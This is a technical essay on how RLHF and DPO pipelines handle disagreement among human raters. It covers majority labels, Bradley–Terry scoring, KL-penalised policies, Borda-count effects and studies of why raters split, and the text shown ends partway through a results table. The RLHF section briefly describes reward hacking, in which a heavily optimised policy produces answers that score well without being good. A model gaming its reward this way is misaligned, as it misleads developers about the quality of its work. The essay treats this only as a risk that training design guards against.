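# Handling Rater Disagreement in AI Training: Modelling It, Abstaining, and Showing It to Users

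## How human ratings train a language model, and where disagreement can be kept

Developers train language models partly on human judgments of which of two answers is better. The people who make these judgments, called raters, are usually paid workers, and they often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found opposed verdicts in over 30 percent of the examples in two collections of ratings. Standard training turns such verdicts into a single score for each answer, which does not record the disagreement. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep that information, some of which change the training and others the answer that the user reads.

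Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her. This question is the prompt. Answer A says to tell her, and answer B says to stay out of it. The prompt and these two answers form a preference pair. Ten raters read both answers and six prefer A, so the rater split is 6 to 4. If the raters hold firm and opposite views, rather than weak preferences, the pair is a contested item. The chatbot could also give a third answer, C, which sets out the case for each choice.

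### From ratings to behaviour

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Without further training, it reproduces the patterns in that writing, including the abusive and biased ones. The dominant remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks its simplest form into four steps. First, raters rank answers. Second, the developer combines the rankings wherever several people judged the same answers. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Fourth, the developer uses the reward model to guide further training of the language model.

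The split depends partly on choices made before anyone votes, including whom to hire and how to word the question. Coyne recounts that Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, used 75 percent agreement with the designers as a soft cutoff for applicants, while Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in the same year, did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a few whose work was very poor. If the designers lean towards telling the friend, OpenAI's rule would probably leave fewer raters who chose B. The wording matters because raters report their own view when asked "Which answer do you prefer?" but guess at the developer's when asked "Which best fits company policy?"

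Then the developer stores the votes. MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, has four raters for each pair. HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs, has three to five, who score each answer from 1 to 5. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard practice is to keep only the majority's choice. Both datasets were first released with only combined labels, and the original release of HelpSteer2 also left out samples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual votes with help from the datasets' creators. In the example, the majority label is "A beats B", the same as it would be after a unanimous vote.

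The reward model is usually a language model too, adapted so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a number. Zhang and colleagues built theirs on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Its use lies in scoring answers that no rater has read, since a training run produces far more answers than people could judge. The most familiar way of fitting it relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

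P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 0.41 gives 60 percent, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90 percent. For each labelled pair, training computes this probability and adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the label favours. If the label favours A, the penalty is 0.51 when the formula gives A 60 percent and 0.11 when it gives 90 percent, so training on that label raises A's score relative to B's.

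The formula assumes that each answer has one score, the same for every rater, and that a vote is a noisy reading of the difference between two scores. On that assumption, the four votes for B are the share expected to go the other way when two scores are close, rather than evidence that some raters apply a different standard. Six people convinced that the friend deserves the truth and four equally convinced that outsiders should keep quiet produce the same 60 percent as ten people who could hardly choose. The formula also determines the predicted result for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60 percent of the time, and B beats a third answer, C, 60 percent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. A must then beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent of the time, regardless of what the people judging that pair would value.

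When a dataset has numerical ratings, as HelpSteer2 does, the reward model can be trained to predict the 1-to-5 score directly by minimising the squared error. It still outputs one number for each answer.

Training then moves to the language model, which the technical literature calls the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. DeepSeek and NVIDIA have trained recent models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports groups of 16. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a heavily optimized policy tends to produce answers that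 score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. On the friend question, if the reward model scores A above B, training makes the policy steadily more likely to advise telling her, even though four raters in ten would have advised against it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and reinforcement learning, and trains the policy on the preference pairs. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each answer's reward score with a measure of how much more or less probable the policy makes that answer than a frozen copy of the starting model does. Training on a label preferring answer A to answer B therefore raises the probability of A relative to B. Coyne describes DPO and its relatives as increasingly popular. Developers who use them don't have to build a reward model, but they also have no separate model whose scores they could examine for signs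 of disagreement among raters.

### How much human ratings still do in 2026

Human raters are no longer the only source of most kinds of feedback. Programs grade answers that can be checked automatically, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running code against its tests. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a single stage of reinforcement learning with "verifiable" rewards that spans mathematics, code, software engineering, chat and safety, so "verifiable" covers more than problems with one right answer. No test case settles whether to tell the friend, and for questions of that kind developers use written rules and LLM judges, which are language models that compare or score answers in place of raters.

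*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports a sharp break with the older pipeline. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output only a score with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it grades. The company prepared training data with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and DeepSeek trains its judging and answering together. The company claims better performance from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", a phrase that doesn't specify how many.

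NVIDIA kept more of the human data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) includes a stage of RLHF with a generative reward model. NVIDIA trained this reward model on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, on part of a public collection of votes from LMArena, a chatbot-comparison site, and on synthetic safety data. NVIDIA prefers generative reward models to Bradley–Terry models because several recent studies found that they generalise better and reduce the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows a similar recipe. The reward model compares every pair of answers that the policy has written to a prompt, working through the strengths and weaknesses of both, giving each a helpfulness score and ranking them.

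Human votes thus reach the policy indirectly, through a judge trained on a single verdict per example. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the judge's own reward depends on how well its output matches a "ground-truth" ranking of the two answers and a "ground-truth" helpfulness score for each. If the raters behind an example had split 6 to 4, the example would not record that split, so the judge could not be trained on it.

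Ratings can also shape written criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained on human preferences between finished reports to write a separate rubric for each research question. On preferences held back for testing, scoring with its rubrics favoured the report people preferred about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent when the model was trained on an LLM judge's approval instead. General rubrics written by people did little better than chance. The gain from human preferences is modest, and the rubrics are still far from a reliable substitute for the people who voted.

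Developers use written rules for some decisions they might otherwise have left to a vote. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA sorts safety-sensitive prompts into response modes, such as a refusal with a brief explanation or an offer of helpline information, before a model writes the example answers for training. On a larger scale, Anthropic aims Claude's later training at a document it calls Claude's constitution. Coyne explains that in constitutional AI, people choose principles and a language model applies them to answers. Rankings from a language model cost much less than those from human raters, and in initial studies they led to similar or better results on benchmarks.

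Anthropic still uses human raters. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that crowd workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but its account of training gives no proportions. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" without separating human preferences from machine preferences. Anthropic's short public summaries (2026) for the newer Claude 5.5 models mention user data but not raters. This is weak evidence of a change, since summaries of that length omit a great deal.

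According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on a risk report by the company, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges. That figure counts exchanges rather than ratings, and it includes deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave. Even so, the size of the operation suggests that Anthropic still relies on human feedback.

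The shift towards judges and rules changes where people disagree, but they still disagree. Whoever writes a rubric for the friend question must decide whether to reward an answer for respecting the friend's right to know or for staying out of another couple's affairs. Ten rubric writers could split 6 to 4 on that choice as easily as ten raters.

### Five points at which the split survives or disappears

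Between the ten raters and the user, a developer has five opportunities to keep the 6 to 4 split or to lose it.

1. The stored labels: instead of the majority's choice alone, the developer can store all ten votes, or the 60 percent share, and train on those.
2. The reward model: a distributional reward model predicts a spread of ratings for an answer where an ordinary one predicts a single score.
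3. The training rule, which converts rewards or labels into changes in the policy: it can push less hard on items where raters disagree, or leave them out, which is one form of abstention.
4. The answer: the policy can learn to decline to take a side, or to give answer C, in line with what Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call Overton pluralism, the aim that an answer cover all the reasonable views on a question.
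5. The display to the user: the chatbot's interface can show, beside the answer, that six of ten raters preferred the advice to tell her and four the advice to stay out of it.

Losing the disagreement at the first point limits what is possible at the others. If the developer stored only "A beats B", the reward model cannot learn from that pair that anyone preferred B, and the interface has no count to show. Answer C depends less on the record, because a developer can write examples of such answers, or a rule that calls for them, without collecting votes. A complete record doesn't guarantee that the disagreement is kept at later points, since a company that has stored all ten votes can still release a chatbot that always advises the user to tell her.

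## What rater disagreement consists of: error, ambiguity, taste and conflicting values

The four raters in ten who voted against telling the friend could have had different reasons. One may have clicked the wrong button. Another may have assumed that the user had only heard a rumour. A third may have found answer B easier to read, and a fourth may believe that outsiders shouldn't interfere in a couple's affairs. All four votes look alike in the dataset. A developer who knew the reasons would throw out the misclick and might clarify the prompt, but would still have to decide how to handle the other two votes.

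### Four kinds of disagreement

An error is a vote that the rater has no valid reason for. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, list carelessness, misunderstood instructions and faults in the rating interface as typical causes. The definition fits a misclick well, but it is harder to apply to a rater who knows less than the others. Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, had three native Arabic speakers rate each of several thousand chatbot answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and justify every score in writing. One prompt asked whether a man can have two wives at once, and the answer implied that two was the limit. Two raters gave it a 1 because the Qur'an permits up to four wives. The third gave it a 5 and wrote only that it suited Islamic culture. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the split to differing religious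 expertise. The third rater understood the task and might have changed the score after learning of the mistake. A developer could therefore reasonably correct that vote, but only with help from someone who knows the subject.

Disagreement comes from ambiguity when raters interpret the prompt or their own instructions differently, and would agree if someone settled the interpretation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. In one answer the chatbot introduces itself as a server, and in the other it imitates the server's command line. The Arabic study includes a harder case, a request for a story about a woman who splits her inheritance equally with her infant brother. One rater gave all six models' stories a 5. Two others gave 1s because the stories praised equal division, which contradicts the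 shares set by Islamic law. An instruction to judge only the writing might have removed the split, but raters might also have argued about whether such a story should be judged only as writing.

Raters differ in taste when they read the request the same way and find the same facts in the answers, but prefer different lengths, layouts or tones and accept that other people may prefer something else. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. A preference for technical depth is less clearly a matter of taste. Another user asked for an explanation of "Schrödinger's cat", a term they had overheard. One answer included the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other described the theory's absurd consequences more generally. A rater who studied physics may enjoy the more technical answer,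 but whether this user could follow it is a question of fact.

Values conflict when raters agree on what the prompt means and what the answers contain, but judge the answers by incompatible standards and think the other side's standard is wrong. In the Arabic study, three raters scored an answer to a question about how someone under the legal age could get beer. One gave it a 5 for refusing to help a minor, and two gave it a 1 because it ignored the religious prohibition of alcohol and advised waiting until the legal age. Some raters disagree about what is true as well as what is good. When the question was "Does God create evil?", one rater praised an answer for distinguishing divine decree from moral evil, and another condemned it for contradicting the doctrine of predestination. This disagreement resembles a conflict of values because clearer instructions or more time would probably not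 resolve it.

### What raters disagree about in two public datasets

Zhang and colleagues examined contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by hand to find out how common each cause of disagreement is. MultiPref's raters compared the two answers directly and could call one slightly better, significantly better, or tied with the other. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately, so the researchers subtracted one score from the other and treated a gap of 1 as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one. They counted a pair as contested if raters preferred opposite answers, unless every preference was slight. Under this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were contested. Counting only pairs with a significant preference on each side lowers the shares to 11 and 15 percent, which makes HelpSteer2 the more divided dataset.

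The researchers examined 100 randomly chosen contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to about 160 percent.

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
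| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or degenerate text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes have little to do with morality. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets, and the moral disagreements are mainly about whether to refuse a request, such as one for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. But the mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness, which may explain why its raters disagreed over safety and HelpSteer2's did not. Raters for a service that mostly gives relationship advice would probably disagree over values far more than the raters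 in either dataset.

The last row counts pairs in which an answer contained a mistake that some raters missed or took less seriously than others did, and taking a mistake less seriously is not itself a rater error. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite the same study to claim that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25 percent of the contested cases. The coding scheme cannot establish that, because none of its ten categories covers a careless or random vote. The 14 and 24 percent figures are therefore neither a count of rater errors nor an upper limit on them.

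The coders also disagreed among themselves. Three of the authors independently coded 50 further pairs from each dataset, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two raters each choose answer A half the time and agree on 70 percent of pairs, chance would give 50 percent, so kappa is 0.4. If each chooses A 90 percent of the time, chance would give 82 percent, so agreement on 85 percent of pairs gives a kappa of only 0.17. The coders reached 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 under a strict test, in which two coders matched only if they assigned exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that gives credit for overlapping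 sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, and the small samples add further uncertainty. A share of 20 percent among 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

Zhang and colleagues report agreement among the original raters of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The raters in the Arabic study reached 0.54 on the same measure, although they dealt with more sensitive topics. The comparison is rough, because the Arabic raters scored single answers from models of very different quality, and people agree more easily when some answers are plainly bad. Kappa also can't distinguish disagreement caused by misclicks from disagreement caused by convictions.

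The right remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. If raters split over length, a developer can adopt a house style or let users set their own. If the prompt is underspecified, the chatbot can ask what the user meant or answer more than one reading. If the split comes from a mistake in an answer, someone should check the fact. Declining to take a side, setting out several views and showing users the split all make most sense where values conflict, as they do in a minority of the contested pairs in these datasets. A reward model that predicts only how widely ratings will spread could predict the same spread for the necklace and the pet, and a training rule based on that prediction would treat them alike.

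### Disagreement and estimation uncertainty

A developer may also be unsure what raters think because too few have voted. More votes reduce this estimation uncertainty, but they don't reduce the disagreement itself. When six of ten raters prefer A, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share in the wider pool runs from about 31 to 83 percent. If 600 of 1,000 prefer A, the interval narrows to between 57 and 63 percent, but the raters are still split 60 to 40.

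With only four raters per pair, as in MultiPref, the result for any single pair is very uncertain. A 2 to 2 vote is compatible with anywhere between 15 and 85 percent of the wider rater pool preferring the first response. A unanimous vote can also mislead, because if the pool divides 60 to 40, four randomly chosen raters will all vote the same way about 16 percent of the time. The dataset can still support conclusions about how often raters disagree overall, since those draw on thousands of pairs.

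A reward model's predictions can be uncertain even when raters agree. A model trained on many questions about infidelity may reliably predict that raters will split 60 to 40, yet have almost no basis for scoring an answer about a rare drug on which every pharmacist would agree. More ratings of similar drug questions would reduce that uncertainty, but collecting more ratings wouldn't make people agree about infidelity. More ratings from the same pool also wouldn't add the views of people missing from it. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters all lived in the United States, so recruiting more in the same way would only measure American raters' views more precisely.

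Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to be less confident in a claim. If experienced clinicians split over a diagnosis, a system trained on their majority label deserves less trust on similar cases, even if many clinicians voted. The same split on a question of taste would be no reason for doubt, because there is no correct answer for the majority to miss.

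### Hidden context

Some disagreements look like indecision only because the dataset leaves out a fact that would explain them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such a fact hidden context, meaning anything that affects the raters' feedback but is not an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, at the expense of the students who need it.

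To model this, Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) for the value of answer a in a hidden context z. The chance of seeing a vote for a over b is then an average over contexts:

P(a preferred to b) = the sum over z of P(z) × [1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise]

Suppose 80 percent of customers have high incomes and all prefer other content, while the remaining 20 percent have low incomes and all prefer the grant information. The formula gives 80 percent for the other content, even though every customer has a clear preference. If the company had recorded income, it would have seen that the 80 to 20 split came from two groups, each of them unanimous.

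Besides facts about the rater, hidden context can include the date of the vote and the instructions. One public dataset from Anthropic combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and a model trained on the mixture gets no label showing which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random lapses of judgment as hidden context. This makes the framework general, but the formula can represent a misclick and a moral conviction in the same way, so it explains how a split can arise but not which splits deserve respect.

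It is also unclear which facts about raters to record. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, reports that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxic language, and that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more strongly than geography or cultural background. For less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings, demographic facts do not consistently explain the differences between raters. A developer who records age and gender may still miss what divides the raters on the friend question, which could be whether a partner has ever cheated on them.

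### Whether disagreement deserves to be kept

Much recent work holds that disagreement is signal rather than noise. Xu, Santosh and Plank go further and call preserving legitimate differences a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because they embody the plurality of human values. The argument is that raters differ for reasons, that those reasons are legitimate, and that training should therefore preserve the differences.

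Altinisik and colleagues had raters explain their scores in writing, so their Arabic study offers some of the most direct evidence that raters have reasons for the scores they give. They examined the 50 answers with the widest spread of scores, all of which had received both a 1 and a 5. In almost all cases, the raters at both extremes gave a coherent justification. Often one wanted an even-handed account and another expected an explicit Arab-Islamic position. But these are the 50 most extreme cases out of 9,738, so they are weak evidence about ordinary disagreements, such as a 3 versus a 4. Some of that ordinary spread comes from how people use the scale. The most lenient raters averaged above 4, and the strictest averaged between 1.0 and 2.1.

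Raters also contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. On two-option items, raters who independently picked the wrong option by mistake 15 percent of the time would be roughly that inconsistent. If four such raters held exactly the same views, they would still split on almost half of all items. Real slips probably cluster on close calls, and Zhang and colleagues filtered out splits in which every preference was slight, so this calculation does not explain their 39 percent. But it does mean that a split alone is poor evidence that any rater had a reason to disagree. Asking the same raters again, or asking them why they chose as they did, would give better evidence.

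A coherent reason can also be a poor one for the task. Fazelpour and Fleisher defend only relevant disagreement, and Xu, Santosh and Plank concede that legitimate variation is still hard to tell from error in practice. Methods that estimate each rater's reliability do not solve this, because they typically assume one true label behind the votes. Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue, against the common view, that dissent matters on objective questions as well as subjective ones. In the marriage example, two of the three raters caught the factual mistake. In a less knowledgeable group, the only person to catch it could have been outvoted two to one. This risk is a good reason to store the dissent until someone checks the fact, but it does not justify training a chatbot to treat the number of permitted wives as an open question.

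Even when raters disagree for legitimate reasons, the conclusion depends on their role. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of that role, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. If the designers would have told the friend, the four votes for B are mistakes. Under the evidence account, raters supply information about something independent of the designers. If that something is a fact, such as a medication dose, a majority label is defensible, because a large group of independent and reasonably competent judges will usually get it right. If it is a community's opinion, the 6 to 4 split is the finding, and a majority label discards it.

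Under the authority account, the raters help decide how the system should behave, like a small legislature. The four cast legitimate votes, which may have lost, rather than making mistakes or supplying data. Coyne notes that majority rule is the default way to settle such disputes and that many people think it binds the losing side, so this account doesn't automatically require training to preserve the split either. It does require a random or representative group of raters and a developer willing to accept their decision. MultiPref's 189 raters came through Prolific, a recruitment platform for online studies, and had no mandate from the public.

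The same choice determines whether low agreement is a problem. Coyne considers kappa and similar statistics suitable when raters are applying the designers' preferences or reporting facts, because those raters should agree, but unsuitable when raters represent a population or exercise authority. A kappa of 0.268 would suggest poor training if the raters were supposed to apply a company's style guide, but would be unremarkable in an opinion poll.

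Coyne proposes a separate process for each kind of judgment. He would generally leave style to the designers, though raters may know more about what customers like. He would measure community opinion on offensiveness and seek binding public input on political controversies. Applied to the table above, this gives raters the weakest claim to decide length and format, two of the most frequent causes of their disagreement. Reasonable people persistently disagree about the friend question, however, and no independent standard settles it. Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate for such questions. The developer has to choose between them before collecting any votes, because the choice affects how the question is worded.

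## What averaging does to a split vote

Ten raters have cast six votes for A and four for B on the friend question, and the developer has to turn those votes into training data for a reward model. Critics of the standard pipeline often say that it averages the votes. "Averaging" can refer to at least three procedures, which treat the four dissenting votes quite differently.

### Majority labels, every vote and mean scores

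A majority label records only that A beat B. The Bradley–Terry penalty on that label shrinks as A's score rises further above B's but never reaches zero, so training on this label alone would widen the gap without limit. In practice, the gap stays finite because training stops early and includes other pairs that pull the scores back.

But the other pairs don't fully correct the exaggeration. Suppose a dataset has hundreds of similar questions about infidelity, and on each one 60 percent of the wider rater pool favours telling the friend. If ten raters vote on each question and a coin toss breaks ties, the majority label favours telling about 73 percent of the time. With 100 raters per question, that rises to about 98 percent, so adding raters makes the labels more one-sided even though opinion in the pool hasn't changed.

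The developer can instead train on every vote, treating the ten votes as ten examples. If p is the probability that the model gives to A, the average penalty is

−0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

The total loss is lowest at p = 0.6, because a higher p would reduce the loss on the six votes for A by less than it would increase the loss on the four for B. The gap between the scores is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Anyone who knows the formula can recover the 6 to 4 split from that gap.

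Mean scores require raters to grade each answer separately. If six raters give A a 5 and B a 2, and the other four do the reverse, the means are 3.8 and 3.2, a gap of 0.6. A reward model trained with squared error is trained to predict those two means. If six raters instead give A a 4 and B a 3, and the other four give both a 3, the means are 3.6 and 3.0. The gap is the same, although no rater preferred B.

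### How a small gap becomes a near-certain answer

Even a reward model that has learned the 60 percent exactly can produce a policy that almost always gives the same advice. The outcome depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers usually measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. Training then maximises

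average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two answers, this gives

odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and the reward gap is ln 1.5, the trained policy's odds of giving A over B are 1.5^(1/β). When β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the policy gives A 60 percent of the time. When β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and it gives A about 98 percent of the time. With the same β of 0.1, a 55 to 45 split becomes 88 to 12, and even 51 to 49 becomes 60 to 40. DPO has the same optimum for the same β and votes, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

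Real policies choose among far more than two answers and rarely reach the exact optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect more than its size. Still, developers choose the weight mainly to limit reward hacking and drift, so any match between a policy's answers and the rater split would be a coincidence.

### Borda count

With more than two possible answers, the one the reward model ranks highest may not be the majority's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on votes from people with different preferences ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda election, a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the alternatives.

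The proof uses the fact that when training ends, the total wins the model predicts for an answer across all its opponents equals the answer's actual total. This ignores a small term that keeps the scores from growing too large. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answers with the most actual wins get the highest scores.

Suppose a fourth answer, D, advises the user to send the friend an anonymous note. Sixty percent of raters rank the answers A, B, D, because they want the user to speak up but think a note is worse than silence. The other 40 percent rank them B, D, A, because they prefer silence but find a note less intrusive than a conversation. Each row below gives an answer's share of the votes against the others.

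| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tell her) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (stay out of it) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| D (send a note) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the other options by 60 to 40, but B has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares gives B a score about 0.31 higher than A's, so the model predicts that B would beat A 58 percent of the time, although B actually loses to A 60 percent of the time. With a KL weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the policy would choose B, which advises staying out of it, about 95 percent of the time. No rater ranks the note first, but including it changes the winner from A to B.

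The theorem assumes that the developer samples every pair of answers equally often. If raters compared A with B much more often than they compared either with D, A would win, so the choice of which answers to compare can decide the outcome. The theorem also assumes that there are unlimited votes and that training can set each answer's score freely. Real reward models have to generalise from one prompt to another, and many prompts come with only two answers, for which Borda count and majority rule agree. Reversals like this one are possible in practice, but the proof doesn't show how common they are.

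Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result in a small simulation. Most options had a fixed value between 0 and 0.8. The rest had an equal chance of being worth a great deal or nothing, and had the highest average values. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average values. This happened because an option worth nothing half the time loses many comparisons, however much it is worth the other half.

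### Stakes and honest voting

Votes record which answer a rater prefers, but not how much is at stake. In the college admissions example from the previous section, 80 percent of customers have high incomes and would rather not see information about the Pell Grant. Suppose each of them loses 1 point of benefit from the time spent reading it, while each low-income student gains 20 points. Showing it to everyone would produce an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. The vote would still be 80 to 20 against showing it, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. With a KL weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the odds of the chatbot showing the other content instead would be about a million to one.

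A better algorithm can't use the same votes to work out how much people gain or lose. To prove this, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two imaginary populations that choose between an answer worth 0 to everyone and a second answer. In the first population, the second answer is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In the other, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50 to 50, so any method that uses only votes must give the same result for both, and that result will be wrong for one of them.

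Numerical ratings capture some of the difference, but the scale limits how much. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest gap a rater can report is 4 points. If every high-income customer reports a gap of 1 against the grant information, and every low-income student reports a gap of 4 in favour, the two groups cancel out (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). The students can't outweigh the customers, even if going to college depends on the grant. A wider scale would help them, but it would also give more influence to anyone with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous.

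A wider scale would also reward exaggeration, since a rater who mildly prefers A can move the mean further by scoring the answers 5 and 1 instead of 4 and 3. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count also rewards misreporting. In the example with the anonymous note, the raters who want the user to speak up lose if they vote honestly. If they all pretend to prefer the note to staying out of it, B's average falls from 70 to 40 percent, and A wins with 60 percent. A would win even if only slightly more than a third of them lied.

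Raters may not actually do this. Paid raters usually see two answers at a time, don't know how the developer will combine their votes, and have little reason to care which advice the chatbot gives. The incentive matters more where people vote to influence the result, such as on a public comparison site or in a consultation on a political controversy.

### What trained reward models do with contested pairs

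In theory, a reward model trained on every vote should show a small score gap on contested pairs and a large one where raters agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each of their two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained some reward models on majority or otherwise combined labels and others on every individual rating, and concluded that both kinds scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs the raters agreed on.

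A model trained by squared error on HelpSteer2's combined labels scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most called the pair a tie. On contested pairs the gap was 1.22, about halfway between those figures, so saying that the model picked a winner "about as decisively" as when raters agreed is a slight overstatement. But when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap rose to 1.34. A model that recognised conflict should have given those pairs a smaller gap than the milder disagreements.

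A second test supports the conclusion more clearly. The researchers treated a small gap as a sign that a pair was strongly contested. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The single-score models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large public reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49 on MultiPref. These scores are all below 0.5, so a small gap was, if anything, a slightly misleading sign.

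Training on every vote made the models less confident even on pairs where raters agreed. On MultiPref, the average probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave to its preferred answer on those pairs fell from 79 to 67 percent. Its AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44. Although the formula preserves the 60 percent for a pair in the training data, these models evidently did not learn to recognise a similar conflict in a new pair. Reward models that predict a spread of ratings are one attempt to add that ability.

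### Five ways of combining ratings, compared

Experiments can test how much the choice of procedure affects the finished policy. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person scored five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. About three people rated each answer, and on 85 percent of answers they did not all choose the same point on the five-point scale. This measure counts even a 4 and a 5 as disagreement, so it is much looser than the one behind Zhang and colleagues' figures.

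The team, led from the Technical University of Munich, then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version. Most of the models were marketed as "uncensored", so they had plenty of room to improve. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in this score from before DPO. The paper doesn't report the size of each training set, so the middle column gives the number of labels that its description implies.

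| Method | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Mean rating, rounded to the nearest point | up to 1,761 | −0.229 |
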